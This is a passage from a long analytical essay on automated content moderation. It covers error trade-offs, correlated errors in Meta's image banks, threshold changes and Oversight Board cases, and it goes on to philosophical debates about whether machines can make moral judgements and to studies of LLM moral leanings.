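An app's average accuracy may also hide poor accuracy in one category. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025) reports that Meta acted on 366 million pieces of spam in the first quarter of 2025 and removed 3.4 million posts for hateful conduct. Suppose, using invented percentages, that spam counts towards the average and that Meta got 92% of its spam removals right. Even if it got only 40% of its hateful conduct removals right, the combined figure would still be above 91%.

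Precision also doesn't measure what the system missed. To estimate recall, a platform has to examine posts that it left up, and violations among them are so rare that a random sample of 10,000 might contain only a handful. Meta instead publishes *prevalence*, its estimate of the share of views that go to violating content. Prevalence is not quite the base rate, because it counts views rather than posts and because Meta has already removed much of what it found. But if a company raises its thresholds, the extra false negatives should increase prevalence.

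### When one mistake is repeated

Two systems can have the same average error rate and still fail in different ways. Suppose 1,000 people post the same permitted cartoon, and each copy has a 2% chance of wrongful removal. If 1,000 reviewers independently judge one copy each, they will remove about 20 copies and hardly ever more than 35. If one entry in a hash database settles all 1,000 cases, there is a 98% chance that every copy stays up and a 2% chance that every copy comes down.

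The expected number of wrongful removals is 20 in both cases, but the spread differs. For n decisions, each with a probability p of error and a correlation ρ between any two of them, the variance of the number of errors is

n · p · (1 − p) · [1 + (n − 1) · ρ]

The standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 4 copies when ρ is 0, as with the independent reviewers, and 140 when ρ is 1, as with the database. Even a ρ of 0.1 raises it to about 44. Classifiers and LLMs fall between these extremes because they treat similar posts similarly. Human reviewers aren't perfectly independent either, because they work from the same guidelines, but they get tired and distracted at different times.

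Scattered errors and uniform errors affect public debate differently. Suppose users post 1,000 copies of a cartoon that the rules allow. If human reviewers wrongly remove 20, the cartoon still circulates and people can see that others were allowed to post it. If an automated system removes all 1,000, the cartoon is effectively banned, though nobody at the company decided to ban it.

In September 2020, during widespread protests in Colombia over a police killing, a Facebook user posted a cartoon resembling the national police crest, in which three officers beat a figure on the ground with batons. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) reports that Meta later added the image to one of its banks of forbidden images, a bank for criminal organisations. Meta said that a reviewer had entered it by mistake. Two reviewers were supposed to agree before an image went into a bank of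 this type.

In January 2022 Meta's software matched the user's post against the bank and removed it. The post was 16 months old and had been viewed three times. There was little urgency to remove it, but the company had set up the bank so that a match alone triggered removal.

Meta removed other copies as well, and 215 users appealed. Reviewers agreed with 210 of them, or 98%, but not with the user whose case reached the Board. Meta rejected his appeal, saying the cartoon broke a different rule, against incitement to violence, but later admitted that the cartoon broke neither rule.

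Each successful appeal restored one post but left the cartoon in the bank. The appeals also triggered an automatic alert to Meta's engineers, but a month later the cartoon was still there. Meta removed it only after the Board took up the case. It then also restored the copies posted by users who had never appealed and cancelled the penalties on their accounts. Meta told the Board how many posts it had removed in total but did not allow the Board to publish the number.

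The Board concluded in its summary of the case that such banks can amplify one reviewer's mistake, and that a high rate of successful appeals should immediately prompt a review of the bank. In response, more of Meta's teams were to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", according to the company's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*. The circuit breaker stops a bank from acting on an image after a small number of successful appeals until someone has reviewed it. Meta declined to publish error rates for its banks because it thought figures for one part of a larger system would be confusing without context.

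Correlated errors have the one advantage of leaving an obvious pattern, which a circuit breaker can detect. When 210 of 215 people win the same appeal, the company can find the cause and reverse every removal at once. It would have to find 1,000 unrelated mistakes by human reviewers one at a time. A hash bank may therefore be easier to correct than a team of people, if someone responds to the alert.

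Software faults can have the same effect across all kinds of posts. Meta disclosed that a bug more than doubled its false positives for what it called "a very brief period" in the last quarter of 2025. It wrote that its error rate for the quarter was otherwise consistent, but did not give the dates of the bug or explain which posts were affected. If Meta usually made about 570,000 of these mistakes a day, the bug would have added at least that many in a single day.

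Correlated errors can also leave forbidden posts up. In early 2025, another bug reduced how much content Facebook removed under its rule against organised hate, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). This kind of error produces no burst of appeals, because people whose posts stay up have no reason to complain.

### YouTube in spring 2020

Companies sometimes deliberately accept more of one kind of error to reduce the other. When the pandemic closed its offices in March 2020, YouTube had far fewer reviewers available. It announced that it would let software remove more videos without human review, and so take down more innocent ones, rather than leave more harmful videos up. For most of these removals, it did not apply the usual penalty to the uploader.

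YouTube reported removing about 11.4 million videos between April and June, up from roughly 6 million in the previous quarter. Appeals rose from about 166,000 to 325,000 and reinstatements from about 41,000 to 160,000, so the share of appeals that succeeded went from about a quarter to about half.

The share of removals that were wrong was probably between 1.4% and half, and appeals alone can't narrow that range much further. The lower figure assumes that every removal nobody appealed was correct. The higher figure assumes that unappealed removals were wrong as often as appealed ones, but fewer than 3% of removals led to an appeal, and people who know they broke the rules are less likely to appeal.

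YouTube brought more of its reviewers back later that year. Its choice seems defensible for child safety and violent extremism, where it had deliberately accepted lower accuracy. It was at least open about the choice, and by withholding penalties it made each false positive less harmful, which improves the tradeoff without changing the threshold.

### After 7 October 2023

Meta made a similar choice after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. It temporarily lowered the confidence its classifiers needed to remove posts from the region under several rules, including those on graphic violence, hate speech and incitement. The Wall Street Journal reported that Instagram had begun hiding comments from the Palestinian territories at only 25% confidence that they were hostile, instead of the usual 80%.

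The Oversight Board examined the consequences that December in its first two expedited cases. One concerned an Instagram video of dead and injured people, including children, after a strike near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza. Meta's software removed it as graphic violence. The user appealed, and software rejected the appeal because a classifier had assigned a high confidence score to the finding that the video broke the rules. No person looked at it until the Board selected the case. The other case concerned a video of a woman pleading with her kidnappers as they took her hostage on 7 October, which Meta had removed under its rule on dangerous organisations.

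Meta restored both videos behind warning screens. The Board agreed with the decision to restore them but criticised the company for keeping them out of recommendations. It also noted that by 11 December, more than two months after the attack, Meta had not returned its thresholds to their earlier level.

The Al-Shifa case closely resembles that of the man with the shooting video. When a company lowers its threshold in an emergency, it catches more incitement, but witnesses also have more to film. The lower threshold also removes permitted posts that score just below the normal one, and these are likely to be more valuable during a war than in an ordinary week, so the trade-off gets worse just when the company is most inclined to lower the threshold.

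### Meta's reversal in January 2025

Meta raised its thresholds in January 2025 to reduce mistaken removals. In December 2024 it was removing millions of pieces of content a day, and it later estimated that one or two in every ten of these removals may have been mistakes, not counting its responses to large spam attacks. Meta also switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, gave other classifiers more signals, and in some cases required several layers of review before a removal.

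Meta said it had halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the reduction at more than 75%.

SMEX, a digital rights organisation, objected that the fall in mistakes was partly a by-product of looking for fewer violations. A company that removes half as many posts with the same precision also halves its mistakes. Figures reported by EMARKETER give this objection some support. Between the first quarters of 2024 and 2025, Meta's removals for hateful conduct fell from 7.4 million to 3.4 million, and its actions against bullying from 7.9 million to 5.1 million. But Meta's precision seems to have improved too. If one or two actions in ten were mistakes in December 2024, its precision was then between 80% and 90%. By the following autumn it was above 90% on Facebook, although Meta may not have measured it the same way both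 times.

Meta reported that the prevalence of violating content, the other side of the trade-off, hardly changed for most kinds of violation. Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose slightly in early 2025, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% of views. Violent and graphic content rose much more over the following year and a half.

| Violent and graphic content on Facebook | Prevalence | Meta's explanation for the change |
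|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| First quarter of 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the work to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes in how reviewers label samples |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |

Meta also attributed a rise in the second quarter of 2025 to its changes, and said that it had taken steps to limit the rise. By Meta's own account, some of the threefold increase came from the new thresholds. These numbers don't show how much, because the labelling changed during the period and wars and shootings produce more footage in some months than in others. The higher threshold makes removal less likely both for the man's video and for footage that the rule forbids.

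The Standard's *Threats to US lawmakers spiked after Meta eased moderation* (2026) describes a study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse. The study analysed nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress in the six months before and after Meta eased its moderation. Violent threats quadrupled and harassment more than doubled. Meta responded that the prevalence of hateful conduct had not increased during 2025, and that it had not received the study before publication.

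Both could be right. Comments aimed at 100 politicians are such a small part of Facebook that threats against them could quadruple without noticeably changing an average taken over all views. But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of Meta's policy from that of a change in the political mood, and the second period began with a new administration. The study is better evidence that things got worse for these politicians than that the thresholds were the cause.

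### Whether the new models make fewer mistakes

Meta now claims it can reduce both kinds of error at once. In November 2026 it told the Guardian that in its latest tests, its newer AI systems made on average 13% fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing its rules and found 10% more actual violations. It had given the same figures by June, as The Decoder reported.

If the claim is true, the models outperform the reviewers without trading one kind of error for another. The improvement is smaller than it may sound, though. Suppose reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 900 of them rightly. If "mistakes" means wrongful removals, the models would remove 990 posts rightly and 87 wrongly. Their precision would be about 92%, compared with the reviewers' 90%, and about one removal in twelve would still be wrong.

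Outsiders can't check Meta's test results. Infobae (2026), an Argentine news site, points out that the published accounts don't explain how Meta ran the tests, what it counted as an error or which languages it included, and that nobody independent has verified the results. It is also unclear which humans the models were compared with. In March, Meta had promised to compare the models with its most experienced reviewers, but the later statement mentions only "humans".

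The same Guardian article quoted anonymous Meta employees who described the change as a mess. According to Harrison Dupré's (2026) summary of their account in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, the systems often misread nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay up. The employees also said that some teams have half their former staff, and one who tried to reach colleagues about a problem found that their teams no longer existed. In June, employees had already complained to the Financial Times about models that blocked or hid harmless content, according to heise online.

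The employees know the work but see only part of it, and many have reason to resent the cuts. Meta has the data, though it also has an interest in presenting them favorably. Their accounts can be reconciled. For example, reviewers might make mistakes in 10% of cases in every language, while the models make mistakes in 7.5% of English cases and 19.5% of cases in other languages. If 90% of the test cases are in English, the models' overall error rate is 8.7%. They then make 13% fewer mistakes than the reviewers overall, but nearly twice as many outside English.

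These numbers are invented, but there is a hint of unevenness in Meta's own results. In March it reported that for adult sexual solicitation its models had cut the rate of mistakes by over 60%. If the average improvement is 13%, the models must do considerably less well somewhere else, and they may be worse than people at some tasks. (The March and November figures may come from different tests, so this is only suggestive.)

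A lower error rate also does not always mean fewer errors. If the models make 13% fewer mistakes per decision but Meta has them make 20% more decisions, the total number of mistakes rises by about 4%.

Repro Uncensored, an organisation that tracks online censorship, has tried to count the mistakes from outside the platforms, and recorded 657 incidents in the first half of 2026. Some news outlets attribute all 657 to Meta. Infobae, relying on the site Tech Times's description of the group's report, attributes 514 of them (about 78%) to Meta's platforms and says the 657 were spread across 44 countries. The lower figure seems safer because it comes with a breakdown.

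The group had counted 210 incidents on Meta in all of 2025, so even 514 in six months is nearly five times the earlier rate. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta allegedly restricted or removed more than 50 organisations' accounts* reports that the 2025 count, up from 81 in 2024, covered account removals and severe restrictions affecting groups concerned with gender, health and justice. Meta denied that censorship was increasing.

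The rise began before Meta announced its new systems in March 2026, so they can't explain all of it. More people may also report incidents to a group as it becomes better known. As Infobae notes, the count doesn't establish that every decision was wrong or that AI was responsible. A few hundred documented cases can't confirm or refute a claim about averages when there are tens of millions of false positives a quarter. They are better evidence of what happens after a moderation decision. Of 296 cases in which someone reported appealing, only 98 had a documented answer.

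### Choosing error rates

The legal scholar evelyn douek argues that moderation is unavoidably a choice of error rates. In *Governing Online Speech* (Columbia Law Review, 2021), she describes platforms moving away from "posts-as-trumps", where a person's right to post generally overrides other considerations. Platforms increasingly weigh speech against other interests, which she calls proportionality. They also accept that moderating at scale will produce mistakes and decide which kind they prefer, which she calls probability.

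On this view, one wrong decision doesn't show that a moderation system is bad, because every possible system gets some posts wrong. Critics should ask whether the company struck a reasonable balance between errors, given the harm each kind does and what the technology can do. A platform might rightly accept many false positives for terrorist propaganda and very few for political satire. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), douek adds that reviewing individual decisions after the fact does little to improve the system that produces them, and that regulators should focus more on how companies design that system.

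The Colombian cartoon supports her on this last point. After 210 people had won their appeals, the bank was still removing the cartoon.

Her view is awkward for the companies too, because if moderation is a choice of error rates, people outside a company can't assess that choice without knowing the rates, at least by rule and by language. Meta refused to publish the error rates of its image banks when the Board asked for them.

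### What a wronged speaker is owed

One objection is that when Meta removes the video of a man who broke no rule, telling him that 91% of the other removals were correct doesn't answer his complaint. Likewise, a court can't defend convicting an innocent person by citing its overall accuracy.

But a court can't promise never to convict an innocent person either, and a society that insisted on that promise would have to close its courts. So the man can't be owed a guarantee against mistakes. Perhaps he could accept a small risk of wrongful removal in advance, if everyone bore the same risk and benefited from a platform with less abuse.

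That defence works only if the risk is shared fairly, and an average error rate doesn't show how it is shared. A platform might wrongly remove 0.1% of permitted posts overall, but 5% of those by a minority who make up 1% of users and write in a dialect that its classifier misreads. Among people who post once a day, someone in the minority would lose a post about every three weeks, while anyone else would lose one about every five years. The minority could reasonably reject this arrangement even if no other threshold produced fewer errors in total.

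There is some evidence of such concentration. *Report accuses Meta of systematically suppressing Palestinian content* (Hamit, 2026) describes a study of 3,520 cases that users submitted to 7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights group, between 2021 and 2025. Only 32.5% involved an identifiable policy violation. Where Meta gave a reason, it cited its rule on dangerous organisations in 57.2% of cases, and in 71.1% of those involving journalists. People bring cases to 7amleh because they think they have been wronged, so these percentages aren't error rates. The study argues that isolated mistakes can't account for the pattern, but it does not conclude that Meta deliberately censored individual users.

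In the cartoon case, the Oversight Board drew on both ways of thinking. It applied a test from human rights law, under which a restriction on speech must be necessary for a legitimate aim and proportionate to it. Removing a post that breaks no rule serves no such aim, so every false positive fails the test, and no moderation system could pass if that were the only consideration. The Board also considered the design of the image bank, and found the result "extremely disproportionate" even for a company of Meta's size. It objected mainly to a system that let one mistake spread so far and last so long.

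A wronged speaker can fairly demand that the company consider his interests when it sets the threshold, and that it not expose him to much more risk than other people without good reason. He can also demand a real chance to have the mistake corrected, for example through an appeal. Even high average precision does not make up for leaving appeals unanswered. Nearly half of the 2,828 appeals that 7amleh submitted for users received no answer.

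These demands don't depend entirely on whether the removal was a mistake. In *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (June 2026), the Oversight Board upheld Meta's permanent ban on an account that had posted severe threats of violence against a journalist. It still raised concerns about due process in how Meta disables accounts, and called for clearer explanations and for human review of difficult appeals.

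## Whether a machine can judge morally

Suppose a boy called Daniel loses his mother in a house fire, and a week later a classmate replies to one of his posts with a photograph of a barbecue and the words "Saved you a seat". A reviewer reads the thread, sees what the picture means to Daniel and removes the reply as bullying. Suppose instead that a program removes it at the same moment, because the picture, the words and the thread together resemble posts that reviewers have removed before. Both removals are correct and protect Daniel equally well, but only the reviewer understands why the reply is cruel.

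If something is missing in the second case, it may only be reliability. A program that has learned to associate flames with bullying might also remove a photograph of a fire crew that a neighbour posted to thank them. Better training could fix that. But understanding may matter even when it makes no difference to which posts come down. In *First Steps Towards an Ethics of Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher John Tasioulas separates how well a machine does a job from the "inherent significance" of giving the job to a machine. He thinks people tend to neglect inherent significance because it is nebulous and contested.

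### Rules and judgement

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser published two objections to autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human operator. They wanted objections that would still hold if the technology became much better. One of them concerns rules:

1. A machine can make moral judgements only if people can write moral judgement down as a set of rules.
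2. No set of rules captures moral judgement.
3. Therefore a machine cannot make moral judgements.

John McDowell had defended the second premise in 1979. He argued that however subtle a moral code was, there would be cases in which applying it mechanically would strike us as wrong. Even philosophers who believe in moral principles often accept that applying them takes judgement. Someone applying a rule against cruelty, for example, has to recognise that a picture of a barbecue can be cruel, and a policy even as long as Meta's can't list every such picture.

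The first premise is the weak one. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, point out that people also struggle to spell out what makes someone an expert at Go, yet programs have become experts. Similarly, nobody at a platform needs to write a rule about barbecues, because a model can learn from thousands of examples how people use innocent pictures to hurt each other, and apply the pattern to a new picture.

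McDowell's observation was about principles that a person could state and follow. It gives no reason to think that a model made of billions of learned numbers must fail in the same way. A defender of the objection might answer that a trained model still follows rules, since the computer only does arithmetic, but this uses "rule" in a different sense from McDowell's.

A remaining worry is that moral judgements are hard to check. A program that plays Go can learn from whether it won, and doctors can check a program's cancer diagnosis with a biopsy. No comparable test exists for whether a joke is morally acceptable, so if the people whose judgements a model learned from were wrong, nothing in the training will reveal the mistake.

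### Acting for moral reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's other objection is about motive:

1. Whoever decides a matter of life and death must act for the right reasons.
2. A machine cannot act for moral reasons.
3. Therefore a machine should not decide matters of life and death.

Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, quotes a case invented by Purves and his co-authors. A sociopath joins the army of a country that is defending itself against an invasion. He attacks only legitimate targets and uses no more force than the rules of war allow, but he just likes following orders, and the suffering he causes means nothing to him. Purves and his co-authors think that anyone uneasy about sending this man to war should be equally uneasy about an autonomous weapon. They don't call for an absolute ban, because a weapon that made far fewer mistakes than soldiers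 do might still be justified.

They had hoped to find an objection that applied to weapons but not to driverless cars. Dombrovszki replies that the objection applies to both, because cars sometimes have to make life-and-death decisions too. That is a good reply to anyone who condemns the weapons and welcomes the cars, but it doesn't show that the objection is mistaken, since someone could accept it in both cases.

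The first premise is harder to defend when applied to content moderation. A reviewer might care nothing for the people she protects and still apply the bullying rule perfectly because she wants her bonus. We might not want her as a friend, but it's hard to see what complaint Daniel would have about the removal. The need for good motives seems to weaken as the stakes fall, and it is slight for most posts.

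The demand is hard to defend even for killing. In a later paper with Skerker, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Purves and Jenkins concede that critics have had difficulty explaining why it should matter much whether a machine or a person kills a soldier.

Another reply is that institutions already make grave decisions without feeling anything. A pension office doesn't grieve with a widow, and she would rather be paid on time than receive condolences with a late payment. Semler (2025) notes in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that many theories count corporations as moral agents although corporations aren't conscious, but also that corporations contain conscious people. This makes the comparison with software only partly helpful. A pension clerk may notice that a form makes no sense for a particular widow, but when software removes a post that nobody at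 the company sees, nobody there can notice a mistake.

The second premise usually rests on the claim that machines lack *phenomenal consciousness*, meaning that it doesn't feel like anything to be one. *Artificial Moral Agents*, by Reiter, Norman and colleagues, reviews the work of Amanda Sharkey, who argues that machines don't truly care about human lives. She thinks they only decide as if they did, so words like "ethical" can't meaningfully describe their decisions.

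Semler disagrees that a moral agent must be conscious. A moral agent has to be able to act, possess moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand morality, and Semler argues that an entity could do all four without feeling anything. On the standard view, for example, acting for a reason requires beliefs and desires. A woman who packs her passport for a trip to Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but believing this doesn't feel like anything. Wanting a marker to write on a whiteboard doesn't have to involve any particular feeling either.

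Having concepts is a harder requirement to meet. Semler thinks it plausible that someone who can think "dogs are cute" and "cats are scary" must also be able to think "cats are cute" and "dogs are scary". Likewise, a machine with the concept of cruelty would have to be able to apply it to new people, pictures and insults, in roughly the sophisticated ways that people do.

So a lack of feeling may not disqualify machines in principle, but this doesn't mean that any existing machine qualifies. A simple classifier that adds up the weights of words surely doesn't. LLMs are harder to place. They can give reasons, but as Chance and Chang's audit suggested, those reasons are not always what produced the verdict. (People make up reasons afterwards too, of course.)

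### Someone who can answer

A different objection starts from the person affected by the decision:

1. Anyone whom a decision seriously affects has a claim to a decider who can justify it to her and answer for it.
2. A machine can do neither.
3. Therefore she has a claim to a human decision.

In AI2050's *Community Perspective* interview, Tasioulas regards it as a massive "if" whether AI systems could make better decisions at all. Even if they could, he asks whether they could adequately justify their decisions and be answerable for them. He also values the reciprocity and solidarity possible when one human being judges another. A juror could one day be a defendant, and a reviewer has probably posted something she regrets.

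In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, Tasioulas (2022) criticises the idea, which he finds common among computer scientists and economists, that ethics is about fulfilling as many preferences as possible. If that idea were right, nobody would have grounds to object to software moderation that satisfied more users than human reviewers did.

Some philosophers add that respecting a person's dignity means bearing the moral weight of a grave decision about her, and that a machine cannot do this. The view is appealing, though one of the better reasons for automating moderation is that it spares reviewers some of this weight.

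A sceptic can also point out that human decisions often don't provide what the argument asks for. If a contractor looks at the man's video of the shooting for a few seconds and removes it, a human has made the decision, but the man will never learn who it was or be able to ask why, so nobody has answered to him. He needs someone who can look at the video again, explain the decision and reverse it if it was wrong. That person doesn't have to be the one who made the original decision.

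Insisting on a human decision may also make the outcome worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human reviewers wrongly remove 20 of every 100 videos like his and software wrongly removes five. If humans made every decision, 15 more people would wrongly lose their videos. Many of them would presumably prefer the software, at least if they could appeal to a person.

For this reason the claim is more convincing as a qualified right. It could bar machines from making certain decisions and let people opt out of the rest or appeal to a human. The number of posts doesn't rule this out. TikTok would need about 4,300 reviewers on duty every day to spend one minute on each video it removed in the second quarter of 2026. That is less than a hundredth of the number it would need to watch everything. It would need far fewer to review only appeals.

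How strong a claim someone has to a human decision should depend on how the decision affects them. Hardly anyone has a serious claim to one about a spam comment. A shopkeeper who loses the account through which she finds all her customers has a much stronger claim, though a quick appeal to a person may satisfy it. An appeal comes too late once a platform has reported a user to the police, so a person should decide whether to make the report.

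### Morality without an inner life

Other philosophers set aside what goes on inside the machine. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen use the term *functional morality* for a machine's capacity to assess moral challenges and respond to them. They place machines on two scales, autonomy and sensitivity to moral considerations. An autopilot has a lot of autonomy and almost no moral sensitivity. A program that teaches medical ethics has some sensitivity but doesn't act on its own.

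Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders require an artificial agent to interact with its surroundings, operate without human intervention and adapt to new situations. Reiter and colleagues explain that whether such an agent counts as moral then depends on whether its actions respect a threshold that people define in observable terms. Engineers can test for this, but a spam filter that retrains itself on user reports might well pass, and Semler is right to call accounts of this kind highly revisionary. We can use them to identify which machines behave acceptably, but not to determine whether the program that protected Daniel judged anything.

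Formosa and Ryan use four levels from the philosopher James Moor. The examples in the middle column are based on theirs, and the last column adds possible counterparts in moderation.

| Moor's level | Example | Possible counterpart in moderation |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical impact agent: what it does has moral consequences | A kettle that can burn someone | A hash match that blocks a witness's upload |
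| Implicit ethical agent: its design makes it behave safely | A cash machine that pays out the right amount | An image bank that stops acting on an image after several successful appeals |
| Explicit ethical agent: it represents moral considerations and applies them to new situations | A car that steers towards the lane with fewer pedestrians, to maximise happiness | Perhaps an LLM that weighs a post's harm against its news value |
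| Full ethical agent: it also has consciousness, intentionality and free will | A human adult | None |

Formosa and Ryan use *artificial moral agent* to mean a machine at one of the last two levels, and they focus mainly on explicit agents. They think people could already build a very simple one for a narrow field such as driving.

### Whether to build moral machines

In 2019 Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins argued that nobody had given a good reason to build artificial moral agents. They rejected the common claim that machines will inevitably need moral skills because they increasingly work in hospitals, homes and other places where they can hurt someone. They replied that a toaster can hurt someone too, so by this reasoning nearly every machine would need moral skills.

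They would make machines safe instead. A lift door needs only a sensor, not views about harm, to avoid closing on people. When a machine is too complex to predict, they would restrict where it operates. Nobody can predict AlphaGo's next move, but this does no harm because the program only plays Go. Robbins later compared this approach to a dishwasher, which is safer than a humanoid robot at the sink because it washes the dishes inside a box.

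Formosa and Ryan agree that a toaster only needs to be safe, but argue that safety is sometimes not enough. Safety keeps a robot from pushing someone into a river but doesn't make it pull a drowning person out. It also doesn't determine whom the robot should protect when it can't keep two people safe at once, or what it should do when safety conflicts with another value, as when a patient refuses her medicine. If there is no time to ask a person in such a case, the machine needs some way to weigh the competing considerations.

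Moderation produces all these situations. Facebook failed to prevent harm when it left up the posts about Meareg Amare. A video of a shooting may help people nearby stay safe but also expose a bystander to revenge. A company also cannot limit a social network to a narrow set of predictable situations, because people post about everything.

A platform can limit some of its automated moderation to narrow tasks. Software that blocks known images of child abuse has a narrow task that nearly everyone agrees on, whereas software that decides what counts as "praise" doesn't. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins are probably wrong that no machine should ever weigh moral considerations. But their approach is sound advice on where to start, and a platform that wants to automate anything beyond such narrow, agreed tasks should have to explain why.

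The two sides also disagree about a car that won't start if the driver has been drinking. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins imagine a woman who has had a few drinks and needs the car to escape a violent partner. They use the case to question whether we know which uses of a machine are immoral. Formosa and Ryan reply that an ordinary breathalyser lock can't consider her situation, while a moral agent might. The filter that removed the Brazilian breast cancer picture couldn't consider the picture's context either.

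Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also fear that people who leave moral decisions to machines will lose the skill to make those decisions themselves. Formosa and Ryan take this seriously, but say it becomes a problem only when such machines are widespread and take over much of our moral work. They note that one machine in a laboratory wouldn't harm anyone's moral skills. That reassurance doesn't apply to platforms that hand most of their review queues to LLMs and dismiss the reviewers.

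Neither side has won broad support among philosophers. Reiter and colleagues looked at ten papers published between 2017 and 2024 and found that only Formosa and Ryan's openly favoured developing moral machines. Two were clearly opposed and the other seven took no side.

### How LLMs judge

Researchers have tested the moral judgements of language models for several years. Delphi, a 2021 system, answered moral questions from the public and could say which of two actions was worse. Its developers trained it on a large collection of people's judgements about everyday situations, and crowdworkers then rated how plausible its answers were. The developers concluded that language models don't convincingly acquire human values from ordinary training alone.

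More recently, Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave 21 models from six companies a questionnaire researchers had written for people. It draws on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's theory that moral intuitions rest on a few *foundations*: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. Each of its 116 short scenes violates one of these foundations or merely breaks a social convention. In a care scene, a teenager chuckles at an amputee on the underground. In a loyalty scene, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year.

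The models rated each scene from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). For most of them, Kirgis asked every question ten times and took the average. Where a company revealed the probabilities behind an answer, he could calculate an expected rating from the three likeliest answers:

E = s₁p₁ + s₂p₂ + s₃p₃

Here s is a rating and p is the probability that the model gives it. A model with a 70% chance of answering 3, a 20% chance of answering 2 and a 10% chance of answering 4 would score 2.9. He then subtracted the average rating given by a nationally representative sample of Americans, whose answers were published in a 2015 study.

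The models ranked kinds of moral violation in roughly the same order as people did. On average they were harsher than people about violations of care, fairness and liberty, and more lenient about loyalty, authority and sanctity. In the United States this pattern is more typical of liberals than of conservatives. The gap between the models and people was widest for loyalty, especially among OpenAI's models.

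Models from Meta and xAI judged breaches of convention at least as severely as people did, while all the others rated them close to zero. For almost every company, the larger and more capable models were further from the American average than the smaller ones.

Kirgis calls these results preliminary. He had only one sample of people and a fairly small set of questions, and he couldn't determine which stage of training caused the differences. He suggests that the loyalty scenes may often set loyalty against honesty, which companies deliberately train their models to value. The companies have since released newer models, which may answer differently.

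Leanings like these could matter for the man who filmed the soldiers. If they were his own country's soldiers, someone who cares strongly about loyalty and authority may think he betrayed them, while someone who cares more about the victims will think he did what a witness should. A model that gives little weight to loyalty might be more likely to treat his video as news. That may well be the right decision, but it would partly reflect a leaning that came with the model and that the platform may never have examined.

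### What the tests measure

A survey like this can show that models have moral leanings and that it matters whose model a platform uses, but not whose leanings are correct. A model whose views are further from the average American's is worse only if the average American's views are the standard, and the researchers who collected the human ratings were measuring what people think, not whether they are right.

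A model's answers to a questionnaire may also be a poor guide to what it does elsewhere. Kirgis cites earlier research in which models gave inconsistent results on two questionnaires based on the same theory. Moderating a post differs even more from rating a one-sentence scene, because the model has to work out what happened before judging it.

Asking people whether they prefer a model's moral advice to an expert's wouldn't settle the matter either. If they preferred the model's, we would know that they found it more convincing. That is useful to know about an adviser, but people may prefer advice because it is well written, and a bad decision can have a well-written justification.

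A more revealing test would change one fact at a time. If Daniel's mother is alive and standing at the grill, the same picture and words are an invitation to lunch. If the classmate sends a photograph of a candle instead of a barbecue, the post is probably still cruel. A model that responds to moral reasons should change its verdict in the first case and keep it in the second. If it did so reliably over thousands of unfamiliar pairs, we could say that it tracked what makes such posts cruel, which is most of what Daniel needs from it. We still would not know whether it understood cruelty as the reviewer did.

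### Whose judgement

All of this is harder when people disagree about the correct verdict. Suppose a woman burns her country's flag on camera to protest against a war. In one country 70% of people would call the video hateful, and in another 20% would. A company trains one model to follow the majority of labels from both countries. If it hires three labellers in the second country for every one in the first, about a third of the labels will be "hateful" and the video will stay up everywhere. If the ratio is reversed, the share will be 57.5% and the video will come down everywhere. The verdict then depends on a hiring ratio that the company may have chosen because of wages.

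Researchers can hide such disagreement without meaning to. ETHICS, a well-known collection of moral judgements for training and testing models, leaves out examples on which its workers disagreed. Its scenarios were also meant to reflect the views of a typical person from the United States. Leaving out doubtful examples makes sense when the aim is to teach a model the basics, but a model can then score very well on the collection without ever being given a case like the burning flag.

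Formosa and Ryan answer that disagreement doesn't stop people from making moral decisions, so it shouldn't stop us from building machines that make them. They add that people agree on a good deal, such as that killing for fun is wrong. In their view, disagreement only makes it harder to decide how to build such machines, including whether users, manufacturers or regulators should choose the settings. This is true, but on a platform the choice of settings is most of the problem. A single model's decisions are much more uniform than those of thousands of reviewers, so one side of a reasonable disagreement about flag burning loses almost every time, even though neither side has made a mistake.

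A platform could let the majority in each country decide. This respects local opinion, but it fails the woman with the flag where her protest is most unpopular and perhaps most needed. The platform could also let users choose their own settings, which works for their own feeds but can't determine whether a video is allowed on the platform.

In a March 2026 statement, the Oversight Board's co-chairs, Aswad and colleagues, wrote that they were concerned about LLMs "effectively deciding what speech should stay on platforms" without human rights necessarily being central. They want companies to explain how they align their models with human rights standards and to audit the models' performance regularly. They also warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and that companies must guard against bias in the models.

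Human rights are a better standard than a majority vote, because they protect people whom the majority dislikes. They would probably protect the burning-flag post in most circumstances. But someone still has to judge whether removing a particular post is necessary and proportionate, and informed people who accept the same standard will sometimes disagree. Aswad and colleagues call for independent oversight whether people or AI systems do the moderating, which suggests they don't expect human reviewers to get it right unaided either.

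A company could at least preserve the disagreement among its labellers by recording how they split on each post, instead of keeping only the majority's answer, and training its models to predict the split. It could then automatically remove a post that 95% of labellers would remove, and send a post that would divide them almost evenly to people who know the country and can explain their decisions.

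## Human oversight when there is little time

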